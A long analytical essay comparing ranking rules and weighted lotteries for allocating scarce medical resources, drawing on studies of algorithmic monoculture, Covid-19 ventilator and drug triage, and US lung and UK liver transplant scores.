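The maximizer's point holds much more generally. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that if a decision-maker can assign probabilities to everything relevant, some rule that doesn't use chance does at least as well as any lottery. This holds even when models disagree, because the clinic can average their predictions and choose whoever has the highest average.

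Chance helps when the decider can't assign probabilities and wants to guard against the worst case. If the evidence doesn't show which of two patients would gain more, picking either one could be wrong, while a coin toss has an even chance of choosing the right patient, whichever one that is. This argument applies better to a panel judging unusual research than to a clinic with records of thousands of earlier patients.

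Jain and colleagues suggest that a lottery may not sacrifice any real benefit, since the scores are uncertain. The 2025 follow-up develops this point by counting the selections that would have turned out equally well. If 50 of 100 people qualify for 25 places, and a model picks 21 qualified people, about 2 × 10¹⁹ other selections would include just as many. But the clinic can identify those selections only afterwards, and a random draw from all 100 people would include 12 or 13 qualified people on average. Uncertainty can make the loss from a lottery small, but it isn't a reason to accept that loss.

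An argument for lotteries based on prediction error therefore needs another reason, such as repeated refusal, learning, or fairness to people whom the scores misjudge.

### Different models or better ones

Varying the models can prevent repeated refusal without drawing lots among patients. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decider's purposes, so choosing one of several equally good models is not in itself arbitrary. They worried instead about using one model on a scale that shuts the same people out of many opportunities, and suggested that deciders choose at random among the good models. Each clinic would then rank its patients as usual, but different clinics would make different mistakes.

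That has risks too. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a model drawn at random from the good ones may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory of them. In the hospital simulations, some qualified patients were not selected by any of the models.

Independent models can also improve the choices themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that take turns hiring from the same pool. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators. When they share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas an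 independent ranking would give it another opportunity to spot a good candidate.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage in a more general version of the model. When firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half what it would be under the best arrangement. The proof assumes that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without some such condition the damage has no limit, so the result gives little assurance where a score is biased against a group.

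None of this supports drawing lots among patients. Fresh rankings help because they add new information, which a random draw does not. Raghavan and Hedden have since argued that pooling estimates is better still. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms chose the best people when they shared a ranking that averaged all their estimates. Separate rankings came close behind, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. They admit that collecting every firm's estimates may be impractical.

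Clinics could also try to resolve the disagreements between their models, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes for equally accurate models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small but varied set of models can estimate the amount of disagreement almost as well as a set of about two million, so finding disagreements needn't take many models. A clinic could then ask a doctor to look at the patients on whom its models disagree. If a doctor has time, this is probably better than a draw for allocating a specialist appointment.

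### Learning about people the clinic never selects

A clinic sees how its treatment works only for the patients it treats. Suppose it estimates that the treatment helps 60 per cent of its usual patients and 50 per cent of another group, but the true figure for the second group is 70 per cent. If it always treats the patients with the higher estimate, it may never discover the error. If it sets aside 50 of its 1,000 appointments for a lottery within the second group, about 35 patients will benefit instead of the 25 it expected, which is enough to cast serious doubt on the estimate. If the estimate was right, about five fewer patients will benefit than if those appointments had gone to the usual patients.

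Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared model. They prove for a simple case with two options that, over a long enough period, people in separate groups are more likely to identify the better option than people who all share the same information. If everyone sees the same unlucky run of results, they can all be put off a good option, whereas separate groups that haven't seen those results might keep trying it.

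A maximizer can accept this argument, because a small loss now leads to better decisions later. But the argument doesn't require a lottery. An agent can instead add a bonus to the scores of people it knows little about, and then rank everyone as before. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of one large company's hiring data in which such a rule chose a more diverse group of candidates than ranking by estimated quality did.

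A draw also lets the clinic measure how much good the appointment did, which it can't learn from the Swiss precision figures. Because chance decides who gets the slot among similar patients, the clinic can compare winners with losers, but only if it follows up both groups.

### Patients whom the score misjudges

Hedden and Raghavan suggest, as Fumagalli does, that fairness may simply favour the strongest claim. But the score may misjudge the patient whose claim is strongest. If it ranks Ada above Ben when Ben's claim is stronger, even someone who believes in ranking must regret that Ben never had a chance.

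A draw would give him a chance and reduce Ada's. The lottery leads to more mistakes than always picking Ada, but spreads them over more people. That is hard to defend for a single appointment between two strangers, but easier when the same score will decide many appointments, because a patient like Ben could otherwise lose every time for the same mistaken reason.

Singh and colleagues add that a draw gives the decider a reason to improve its data. A decider that ranks candidates loses little by ignoring a group it knows nothing about, because it can always choose someone from a group it knows. If it has to give each member of the unfamiliar group a chance in line with the evidence, its results suffer until it learns to tell them apart. An online shop or an employer would then bear more of the harm from its own ignorance, which it can reduce. In a clinic, much of that harm would fall on patients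 who lost the draw.

A draw can do little about an error that all the models share. In the hospital data, every equally good model gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick White patients. With a quarter of the places available and 32 per cent of patients qualified, the Black patients selected had on average 11 per cent more chronic illnesses than the White patients selected, even in the least unequal result of the draw around the cut-off. This suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. A British liver-transplant score also seems to have systematically disadvantaged younger patients. Patients whom such a score puts far below the cut-off never enter the draw. The clinic could widen the draw to include them, but that would also let in many people whose low scores were correct. Correcting the score instead would help the misjudged patients directly.

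## Ventilators and pandemic medicines: what a lottery costs and whom it reaches

In the clinic example, the weighted lottery reduced expected health by 1.2 months, but that figure was based on invented benefits. The Covid-19 pandemic provided real data. American hospitals drew up rules for rationing ventilators. Researchers later applied those rules to the records of patients who had all received ventilators, and counted how many survivors each rule would have turned away. During the pandemic, a health system in Pittsburgh also held weighted lotteries for scarce medicines.

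### How hospitals score patients

Nearly all the protocols begin with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score from 0 to 24 for how badly six organ systems are failing. Patients with low scores are more likely to survive, so they get priority. Many protocols add penalty points for other serious illnesses, and some use age, in the score or to break ties.

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes how six Boston-area hospitals scored patients in spring 2020 in case they had to ration care. A patient got one to four points for organ failure, plus two for a major underlying illness or four for one likely to cause death within a year. Totals of 1 or 2 meant the highest priority and totals of 6 to 8 the lowest. When a patient who died in hospital was compared with one who survived, the survivor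 had the higher priority about 79 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The hospitals found enough beds and never had to use the scores to ration care.

Protocols that share the SOFA score can still disagree. *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six of them to nine invented patients competing for three ventilators. A 57-year-old man with advanced multiple sclerosis but little organ failure qualified under New York's protocol, while a Florida hospital group's protocol excluded him. A nurse with severe organ failure got a ventilator only under California's protocol, because of her job. Even if a ranking rule leaves nothing to chance within one hospital, whether a patient gets a ventilator can depend heavily on which hospital they are taken to.

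### One bed for two patients

Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, tested six allocation rules on 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York. All the patients were adults who had received a ventilator, and about 73 per cent had survived to leave hospital. In each of 1,000 runs, the simulation paired the patients at random and gave each pair's one bed to the patient the rule selected. The researchers assumed that the patient who got the bed fared as in real life and that the other died.

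| Rule | Survived | Extra lives per 1,000 patients | Extra years of life per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 36.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Maryland: SOFA bands and other illnesses | 37.1% | 8.5 | 420 |
| New York: three SOFA tiers | 37.6% | 13.1 | 410 |
| Full SOFA score | 38.0% | 16.6 | 840 |
| Colorado: SOFA bands, other illnesses and age | 38.9% | 26.3 | 2,680 |
| Ten-year age bands, youngest first | 39.2% | 29.1 | 3,420 |

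The equal lottery therefore saved between 8 and 29 fewer lives per thousand patients than the alternatives. Age bands saved the most lives because age predicted survival well among these patients: 93 per cent of those under 25 survived, but only half of those over 85. Ranking by age also saved the most years of life, so saving lives did not conflict with saving years in this hospital system.

New York's protocol breaks ties by lottery. It put 86 per cent of the patients in its top tier, so about three quarters of random pairs would tie. Yet the protocol saved 13 of the 17 lives that ranking by the full SOFA score saved. Most of the benefit came from separating patients with severe organ failure from the rest, which a near-tie lottery with wide bands can do. Herington and colleagues give more weight to the remaining three or four lives. They suggest that finer bands save more people, and that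 a hospital must balance this against the value of treating similar patients alike.

No rule saved nearly as many lives as perfect foresight could have. About 92 per cent of random pairs would include at least one survivor, so a hospital that knew who would live could have saved 46 per cent of all patients. That is 100 more lives per thousand patients than the lottery, whereas ranking by age saved only 29 more. The available scores predict survival poorly, so replacing them with a lottery loses fewer lives than it would if they were more accurate.

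Herington and colleagues didn't test a weighted lottery, but we can estimate its effect from their design. Suppose the hospital gave the patient in the younger age band a 75 per cent chance of the bed. It would follow the age ranking three times out of four and reverse it once. A reversal loses as many lives on average as following the ranking gains, so the hospital would keep half the ranking's benefit, or about 15 lives per thousand.

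Weights in proportion to patients' chances of survival would keep much less of ranking's advantage over a coin toss. In Rochester, 76 per cent of patients in the best SOFA tier survived, compared with 56 per cent in the middle tier. If one patient from each tier needed the same bed, proportional weights would give them a 58 and a 42 per cent chance of getting it. The patient who got it would survive 67.5 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent with a coin toss and 76 per cent with ranking. As the general formula for the loss from a draw implies, proportional weights do little when claims are this close. A hospital that wanted its lottery to save many more lives than a coin toss would need much steeper weights.

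### When only a few people must go without

The choice of rule also matters less in the Rochester simulation when shortages are mild, because patients compete only in pairs. With nine beds for every ten patients, eight of every ten pairs receive two beds each and only two pairs have to compete. Every rule therefore keeps about a fifth of the advantage it has when all pairs compete, and age bands saved only about 5 lives per thousand. A real hospital that was a few beds short would compare all its patients and turn away those with the worst prospects.

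In the Massachusetts comparison, Riviello and colleagues took the 244 patients who had received ventilators and imagined being 30 ventilators short. Turning away everyone in the lowest-priority group would have killed 8 people who in fact survived. By the researchers' count, an equal lottery would have killed 23, but that number looks too high. When they imagined being 140 ventilators short, 63 per cent of the people refused by the lottery (88) were survivors who would have died without a ventilator. At that rate, 30 refusals would kill about 19, which is still more than twice as many as turning away the lowest-priority group.

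In the larger shortage, 76 patients who in fact survived would have died under the priority score, compared with 88 under the lottery, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Using the corrected figure for the smaller shortage, ranking would have saved 11 or 12 more of the 244 patients than the lottery in both cases, or 45 to 49 more lives per thousand. That is a larger gain than any rule achieved in Rochester. It seems easier to identify a few patients whom a ventilator probably won't save than to rank everyone else. An eligibility threshold could therefore prevent many of the extra deaths under a lottery when the shortage is mild.

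Bhavani, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19*, had earlier used random pairs to study 998 patients around Chicago. With one ventilator for every two patients, 31.1 per cent survived under an equal lottery and 32.9 per cent under SOFA tiers. Survival rose to 33.5 per cent when the rule also considered other illnesses and used age to break ties, and to 34.7 per cent when the youngest went first. The lottery therefore saved 18 to 36 fewer patients per thousand than the other rules. But only 2.6 per cent of patients aged 80 or over survived under the youngest-first rule, compared with 24 per cent under the lottery.

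### The same score in different cities

Whether a score disadvantaged Black patients depended on the hospital. In Chicago, Black patients had more organ failure than White patients, with average SOFA scores of 9.2 and 7.5 respectively. Under SOFA tiers, 29 per cent of Black patients survived, compared with 33 per cent of all patients. Under the lottery, survival did not differ significantly by race. In Boston, 15 per cent of Black patients were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 8 per cent of all other patients.

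Rochester's results went the other way. Black and Hispanic patients there were younger than White patients and had slightly lower SOFA scores, so every ranking rule gave them at least as many ventilators. Compared with the lottery, age bands saved 102 more lives per thousand Black patients, 144 per thousand Hispanic patients and 4 per thousand White patients. New York's protocol saved 16, 11 and 14 more, so the gaps between groups were much smaller. Herington and colleagues describe choosing the protocol for its smaller gaps as levelling down, because many more Black and Hispanic patients would die than under age bands, while only about nine more White patients per thousand would be saved.

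An equal lottery for ventilators gives patients from every group the same chance, but a disadvantaged group may not do better under it. In Boston, neither the lottery nor the score consistently saved more lives within any racial group. A hospital would have to test a score on its own patients before deciding that a lottery protects them from it.

### Patients who keep needing the ventilator

All three simulations model a one-time decision about who gets a ventilator. Under most real protocols, staff reassess patients every few days and take the ventilator from those who aren't improving. But *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020 COVID-19 Surge* (2023) found that New York's rules moved ventilators from patients with a better chance of survival to patients with a worse one. In that simulation, most of the rationing happened after patients' trial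 periods on a ventilator.

In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic simulation that follows 2,365 New York patients day by day and compares eight rules, including an equal lottery and a queue. They object that the one-time designs treat patients as if they all arrived together. They leave the survival results for a later paper.

Their lottery draws again each day among everyone who needs a ventilator, so those results will need careful reading when they appear. If there were enough ventilators for 80 per cent of patients, someone who needed one for ten days, the median in Boston, would have only an 11 per cent chance of keeping it throughout. This is Broome's worry about the sailor who wins draw after draw and then loses the last one. A hospital could avoid this by letting winners keep their ventilators for a fixed trial period, and a poor result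 for daily draws would be weak evidence against that kind of lottery.

### Choosing weights for a scarce drug

The weighted lotteries that hospitals held were for medicines. The New York Times' *Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First* traces the idea to a phone call in which Parag Pathak, one of the economists who developed reserved shares, told the Harvard physician Robert Truog that charter schools already used weighted lotteries to favour children from certain neighbourhoods. Hospitals turned out to have enough ventilators but ran short of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Douglas White at Pittsburgh thought a lottery would work much better for remdesivir than a points system.

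*Weighted Lotteries and the Allocation of Scarce Medications for Covid-19* (Jansen and Wall, 2021) illustrates the idea with marbles in an urn. Each eligible patient gets 10 marbles. Essential workers get an extra 50, people who would benefit more get an extra 10 or 20, people from disadvantaged groups get an extra 10, and people who took part in research on the drug get an extra 10. Staff then draw marbles until the medicine runs out. A disadvantaged essential worker who would benefit greatly has 90 marbles, nine times the minimum.

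Jansen and Wall prefer this weighted lottery to a list of priority tiers, partly because of Broome's objection to sudden jumps. They also argue that tiers are poorly suited to overlapping reasons. If essential workers come first and disadvantaged people third, an essential worker who is also disadvantaged gains nothing from being disadvantaged, whereas in the lottery each reason adds marbles. They would still allow absolute priority for a few people, such as health workers whom a hospital can't replace.

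They accept that no argument can show that the right bonus is 50 marbles and not 40. They want doctors, nurses, ethicists, patient advocates and community leaders to set the weights together through a fair and open process. But they would reject a lottery weighted by ability to pay, or an equal lottery, even if that process chose it. They add that the exact weights matter less because some people qualify for both bonuses. An essential worker who is also disadvantaged gets the same total whichever bonus is 50 marbles and whichever is 10. But the choice matters a lot to people who qualify for only one. An essential worker who is not disadvantaged would drop from 60 marbles to 20 if the bonuses were swapped.

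The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020), which White, Truog and Pathak helped to write, uses weights that differ much less. A hospital first divides the number of courses of medication it has by the number of eligible patients it expects. With 25 courses for 100 patients, an ordinary patient has a 25 per cent chance. The hospital adjusts this chance for three characteristics.

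| Patient | Multiple of the ordinary chance | Chance of an offer |
|---|---|---|
| No special characteristics | 1 | 25% |
| From a deprived area | 1.25 | 31% |
| Essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Essential worker from a deprived area | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die within a year of another condition | 0.5 | 13% |
| Likely to die within a year, and either an essential worker or from a deprived area | 0.75 | 19% |

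The policy gives a reason for each adjustment. Essential workers, who include bus drivers and shop staff as well as nurses, keep society running and take risks to do so. People in very poor areas were dying of Covid-19 at more than twice the rate of people in the least poor areas. People close to death from another condition have less to gain. These reasons don't explain why the bonuses are a quarter and the penalty is a half.

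Staff pick a random number from 1 to 100 for each patient while two people watch, and offer the drug if the number is no higher than the patient's percentage chance. Patients can appeal if the team got a fact about them wrong, such as where they live, but not because they object to the weights.

Separate draws suit a hospital whose patients arrive over several weeks, because nobody has to wait for other patients to arrive and a later arrival doesn't reopen an earlier draw. But separate draws can produce more winners than there are courses. If 30 of the 100 patients came from deprived areas, 30 were essential workers and 10 were close to death, the hospital would need 27.5 courses on average and have only 25. Dividing every chance by 1.1 would bring the average down to 25, but the number of winners would still vary, and about one time in ten there would be 31 or more. The policy deals with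 this only by letting hospitals recalculate the chances as supplies and patient numbers change.

The Pennsylvania Department of Health, in its *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19*, offered hospitals the same weights as an example. It advised against equal lotteries and queues, arguing that neither reduces health disparities or sends medicine where it would most benefit the community. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large health system, used the weights for remdesivir from May to July 2020. From June, UPMC also raised the chances of pregnant patients, according to slides by its pharmacist Erin McCreary, *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (2024).

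### 450 doses for 10,834 people

UPMC's later lottery is the better documented of the two. In December 2021, UPMC learned that it would receive 450 doses of tixagevimab with cilgavimab, an antibody medicine that helped prevent Covid-19 in people with weak immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC gave them out.

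A committee designed the process in two weeks. It rejected both a queue and referrals by doctors because it thought they would deny some people a real chance and probably widen disparities. A patient whose doctor hadn't heard of the medicine, for instance, would not have got a referral. Staff instead searched electronic health records for eligible people, so nobody had to apply.

More than 200,000 patients might have qualified. The committee sorted their conditions into three groups and entered only the 10,834 people least likely to respond to a vaccine. This threshold excluded about 95 per cent of potential claimants from the first draw and raised the average chance for those entered from about 0.2 per cent to 4 per cent.

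People from the most deprived neighbourhoods had two entries in the draw, and everyone else had one. McCreary's slides describe other weights as impractical this time. The 1,800 people from deprived neighbourhoods held 3,600 of the 12,634 entries, so their expected share of the doses was about 28.5 per cent. They won 29.1 per cent, a difference well within the range of chance. In simulated draws without weights, they won 16.6 per cent.

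| Group | Eligible | Won a dose | Received it | Share of eligible people who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived neighbourhoods | 1,800 | 131 | 36 | 2.0% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 9,034 | 319 | 89 | 1.0% |
| Black | 767 | 41 | 3 | 0.4% |
| White | 9,822 | 402 | 118 | 1.2% |

Only 125 of the 450 winners received the medicine. Of the rest, 181 declined it, 86 didn't respond to repeated phone calls, 46 were ineligible by the time staff reached them, and 12 dropped out before the injection. The weights still worked as intended for deprived neighbourhoods. Winners there were as likely as other winners to receive the medicine, so residents had twice the chance of getting it.

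Black patients won 41 doses, about nine more than they would have won without weights, but only three of the winners received the medicine. That is 7 per cent of Black winners, compared with 29 per cent of White winners. At that rate, the nine extra wins led to less than one extra injection. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference from White patients is too large to attribute to chance. The difference had several causes. Black winners were less likely than White winners to be reached by staff, more likely to be found ineligible, and more likely to refuse the medicine when reached.

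UPMC had tried to prevent this. It opened 22 infusion centres, arranged transport, sent nurses to some patients' homes and gave callers a script in plain language. The medicine was free, but some patients faced a charge for the injection, and many who refused mentioned money. The callers were also strangers offering an unfamiliar drug that regulators had authorised only for emergency use. If an agent drew the winners and sent each of them a single message, even fewer would probably turn up for treatment, so a clinic needs to track who turns up as well as who wins.

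The study didn't measure infections or deaths, so it can't show how many lives, if any, were lost because of the lottery. UPMC held new draws as more doses arrived and had offered the medicine to everyone in the top group by February 2022. So for most people in the group, losing the first draw meant waiting, which is a much smaller loss than going without a ventilator.

### Disability, age and race in the weights

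Hospitals can't always use the weights that would save the most lives. Massachusetts published its first guidelines on 7 April 2020 and revised them within two weeks, after critics objected that penalizing patients for other illnesses would disadvantage disabled people and minorities. The new version asked doctors to estimate whether a patient would live for one year or five.

Walsh and colleagues report that the federal health department's civil rights office issued guidance in 2022, and that several states then changed their protocols to comply with federal rules against discrimination. They think many penalties for existing illnesses could still face legal challenges, especially when a hospital hasn't individually predicted whether the patient will survive to leave hospital. Pennsylvania's lottery halves the chance for people likely to die within a year, which leaves it somewhat open to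 that objection. Doctors judge each case individually, but they are predicting survival well beyond the hospital stay. Such a patient still has a 13 in 100 chance, whereas a ranking rule with a heavy penalty could leave the same person with none.

Whether to rank patients by age is a harder choice. Doing so saved the most lives in both Rochester and Chicago, but Herington and colleagues call the legal status of such protocols uncertain. Although the federal office has explained how hospitals may consider age, Walsh and colleagues say that using age remains controversial and needs careful justification. Pennsylvania's framework bars hospitals from excluding anyone because of age and keeps patients' ages from the team that runs the draw.

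Pennsylvania's guidelines also barred UPMC from giving weight to race directly. Jansen and Wall's extra marbles for certain racial groups would have broken that rule. Neighbourhood was a legal but imprecise substitute. Among eligible patients, 45 per cent of Black people lived in deprived neighbourhoods, compared with 14 per cent of White people. More than half of the Black patients therefore had only one entry. White patients still made up 79 per cent of those with a second entry because there were far more of them.

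A hospital could keep race, age and disability out of an allocating agent's inputs, as Pennsylvania did with its human teams. Somebody would still have to judge who was likely to die within a year, and a doctor making that judgement usually knows the patient's age and disabilities. Pennsylvania told doctors who were unsure to assume the patient would live longer than a year.

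## Organs: what happens when a score decides everything

Many hospitals drew up ventilator scores in 2020 and never used them, but transplant services rank patients every day and hardly ever draw lots. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) puts the American waiting list at about 100,000 people, while hospitals carried out just over 49,000 transplants in 2025. Organ allocation offers the longest record for judging whether an agent should simply give scarce goods to the strongest claimants.

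### How the American lung score ranks an offer

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Since March 2023 the OPTN has ranked lung patients by a Composite Allocation Score out of 100. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the parts of the score. Under the original weights, patients could get up to 25 points for urgency, based on how long they would probably survive without a transplant, and up to 25 for expected survival over the five years after one. Another 15 points went to people whose blood type, antibodies or height ruled out many donors. Being under 18 was worth 20 points, and having donated an organ was worth 5. The last 10 depended on how far the lungs would have to travel.

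A patient's score changes with each donor. When lungs become available, a computer scores the possible recipients for that pair of lungs and lists them from highest to lowest. Staff at an organ procurement organization, which recovers organs and finds recipients for them, offer the lungs to the first patient's hospital. If the surgeons there decline, the offer goes to the next patient's hospital.

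Suppose two adults, Eva and Dev, are equally easy to match and would do equally well after a transplant. Eva is more urgent, but Dev's hospital is much closer to the donor. In May 2026 the network raised the maximum for distance from 10 points to 15 and cut the points for everything else by about 6 per cent.

| Points for | Eva, old weights | Dev, old weights | Eva, new weights | Dev, new weights |
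|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18 | 9 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Survival after transplant | 18 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Distance | 2 | 9 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Total | 38 | 36 | 37 | 39 |

The example assumes that both patients keep the same share of the distance points, although the network also changed how it converts miles into points. The new weights move the first offer from Eva to Dev, though neither patient's health has changed. If the totals were used as lottery weights, Eva's chance would have fallen only from 51 to 49 per cent. A defender of ranking could reply that near-even odds give too little weight to Eva's need, which is twice as urgent as Dev's.

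Early results for the new lung score were good. A study by Mary Raddawi and colleagues, covered in HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes*, compared three periods. Before November 2017, 11.2 per cent of patients died on the list or left it because they had become too ill. From then until March 2023, the figure was 8.4 per cent. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* gives 4.1 per cent under the new score, which is a fall of 63 per cent since the first period, not the 75 per cent in the title. Some of that fall came before the score was introduced. The last group also covers only one year, so its patients may have had less time to die.

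*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, also finds more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Short patients and women seem to have gained. Patients with blood type O, who can take organs only from type O donors, still do worse than others. In a comment published by HRSA, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, explains that the new score dropped a rule giving priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, and that simulations had underestimated how much this would hurt type O patients. The network raised type O patients' points in September 2023, and the 2026 change took some of those points away.

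### When staff leave the ranked order

A ranking can't work as intended if staff don't follow it. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, by Halpern, Singh and colleagues, covers 7,914 American transplants from September 2021 to June 2024. Staff bypassed patients at the top of the list in 4 per cent of transplants before the new score and 10 per cent after it. The rate ranged from zero to 30 per cent among procurement organizations. In October 2025 HRSA also found, in a preliminary analysis, a rise that coincided with the new score.

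One possible reason is that the new order mixes patients from more hospitals. The top 25 patients now typically come from about 15 transplant programmes, up from 8 (OPTN 2025, minutes of the lung committee's 30 October meeting). The first programme has an hour to answer and each later one has half an hour, so reaching the twentieth patient can take more than 11 hours. But most departures from the order happened among the first 25 patients, before the longest delays had built up. HRSA officials suggested that bypassing had become a habit, or that staff were sending lungs to hospitals they expected to accept.

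The lungs that staff placed this way came more often from medically complex donors and went to patients who were less ill and further down the list. These recipients died within 30 days at about the same rate as other recipients. Staff may therefore have kept some lungs from being wasted, but Halpern and colleagues didn't follow the bypassed patients, so these figures don't show how many of them died waiting.

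One lung transplant in ten thus followed neither the ranking nor a lottery. Stone's argument that a draw keeps out bad reasons has some force here, because a procurement organization's relationships with hospitals can influence who gets an organ when the ranking is bypassed. But a draw would also exclude what the organization's staff know about which surgeons will take a difficult lung.

The network's lung committee saw preliminary simulations in which putting more weight on distance shortened journeys but probably raised deaths on the waiting list and widened the gap for type O patients. The committee opposed any change likely to raise deaths, and several members preferred offering lungs to several hospitals at once. The board still voted to change the weights on 20 November 2025, under an emergency procedure that let the change take effect before the public could comment.

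The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), backed by 17 other patient groups, objected that the board had overridden a unanimous committee, and argued that out-of-order placement had largely resolved itself. The main international society of heart and lung transplant specialists has since joined the Foundation's campaign. Some people who commented to HRSA welcomed action, saying that placing organs out of order erodes public trust. HRSA itself doesn't expect the change to end the practice. Sinha would instead include each hospital's likelihood of accepting an organ when setting the order, so that staff have less reason to depart from it.

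The network had planned similar scores for other organs. Lynch (2025) explains in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* that HRSA paused this mainly for lack of money, but wants a plan for fixing the lung problem before the work resumes.

### The British liver score

The American score combines several values, whereas the British liver score comes close to pure maximizing. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how a working group set up in 2013 looked for the scheme that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by benefit, and the Transplant Benefit Score came into use in March 2018.

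For each donated liver, a model uses 16 facts about each patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor. It predicts how long the patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions, in days. The predictions stop at five years, so nobody can score more than about 1,826.

After the change, livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Death rates became similar across age groups, and fewer people died in their first months on the list. Among 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, the median score was 1,317 for those aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. The model predicted that both groups would live about 1,600 days of the five years after a transplant. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older patients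 and 861 for the younger ones.

A younger patient could therefore be very ill and still rank far from the top. Many younger patients needed a score above 60 on UKELD, the usual British measure of severe liver disease, before they were likely to be offered a liver. Some older patients were as likely to be offered one with a score below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list.

The five-year limit explains some of this. Suppose a 65-year-old would live nine months without a liver and 12 years with one, while a 30-year-old would live 29 months without and 35 years with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains almost three times as much. If the count stops at five years, the older patient gains 51 months and the younger one 31.

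The best defence of the score is that the older patient can't wait and the younger one can, so giving this liver to the older patient may save both, provided the younger one gets another in the next 29 months. Equalising death rates across ages is also a respectable aim. But the timing argument relies on the predicted 29 months, and limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list records may make such predictions wrong.

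NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the scheme up to September 2025. Depending on the year, between 6 and 12 per cent of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Before the scheme, the figure was 10 or 11 per cent, so the improvement hasn't been steady, and the pandemic disrupted some of the years in between. Survival in the first year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. The policy in force since October 2025 still uses the score.

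A maximizer can blame these problems on the model and ask for one that looks further ahead. Such a model would help more than a lottery if someone built it. Until then, a national ranking repeats the same error for every liver, and that is the argument for chance based on model error. If the score measured benefit correctly, a weighted draw between two patients with the Edinburgh medians would give the younger one a 35 per cent chance and lose an average of 213 days of benefit, or 16 per cent of the best outcome.

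### One liver in ten

The British scheme already contains a weighted lottery. Before ranking patients for a routine adult liver, the software picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90 per cent chance of picking the main list, which it ranks by benefit, and a 10 per cent chance of picking the second, which it ranks by waiting time. The second list is for patients with less common reasons for a transplant, called variant syndromes, such as polycystic liver disease. NHS Blood and Transplant bases the two probabilities on each group's share of new registrations.

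By September 2025 the draw had sent 491 of 4,910 livers to the second list. Patients on that list received 209 of them, about 8 per cent of all livers transplanted through the two lists, and made up about 7 per cent of adult registrations. The draw therefore gave the smaller group roughly its share without taking extra time or requiring anyone to compare years of life with years of severe symptoms.

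The scheme does not use chance to rank patients on the main list. The software calculates the score to five decimal places, so one patient can be ranked above another because of a predicted difference of less than a second of life. If two scores are equal, the patient with the lower registration number comes first. Broome's objection to letting a tiny difference settle everything applies here as clearly as in any real case.

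### What waiting does for people who lose

Transplant services rank patients again for every organ, so someone who loses today can win next month. If the ranking gives points for waiting, it can guarantee that they eventually win. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo compete for one organ a week with claims of 5, 3 and 2. Each week after the first, a new patient arrives with a claim of 4.5. Without points for waiting, Ben and Cleo never get an organ. If each loser gains one point a week, Ben gets one in the third week and Cleo in the fifth.

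A weighted lottery would give Cleo an immediate chance of an organ but would never guarantee her one. Against two patients with claims of 4.5 each, she would win 2 times in 11, and she would have about a 13 per cent chance of losing ten such draws in a row. For patients who can safely wait, points for waiting seem better than lottery tickets, because they meet Broome's demand that weaker claims get some satisfaction by eventually giving those patients organs.

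Under the two main scores, however, patients rise mostly by getting sicker, because the lung score gives no points for time on the list and the liver score ranks by predicted benefit. Sinha thinks this has encouraged doctors to refer lung patients later, since moderately ill patients gain nothing from joining early. A patient with a serious but stable illness may never rise.

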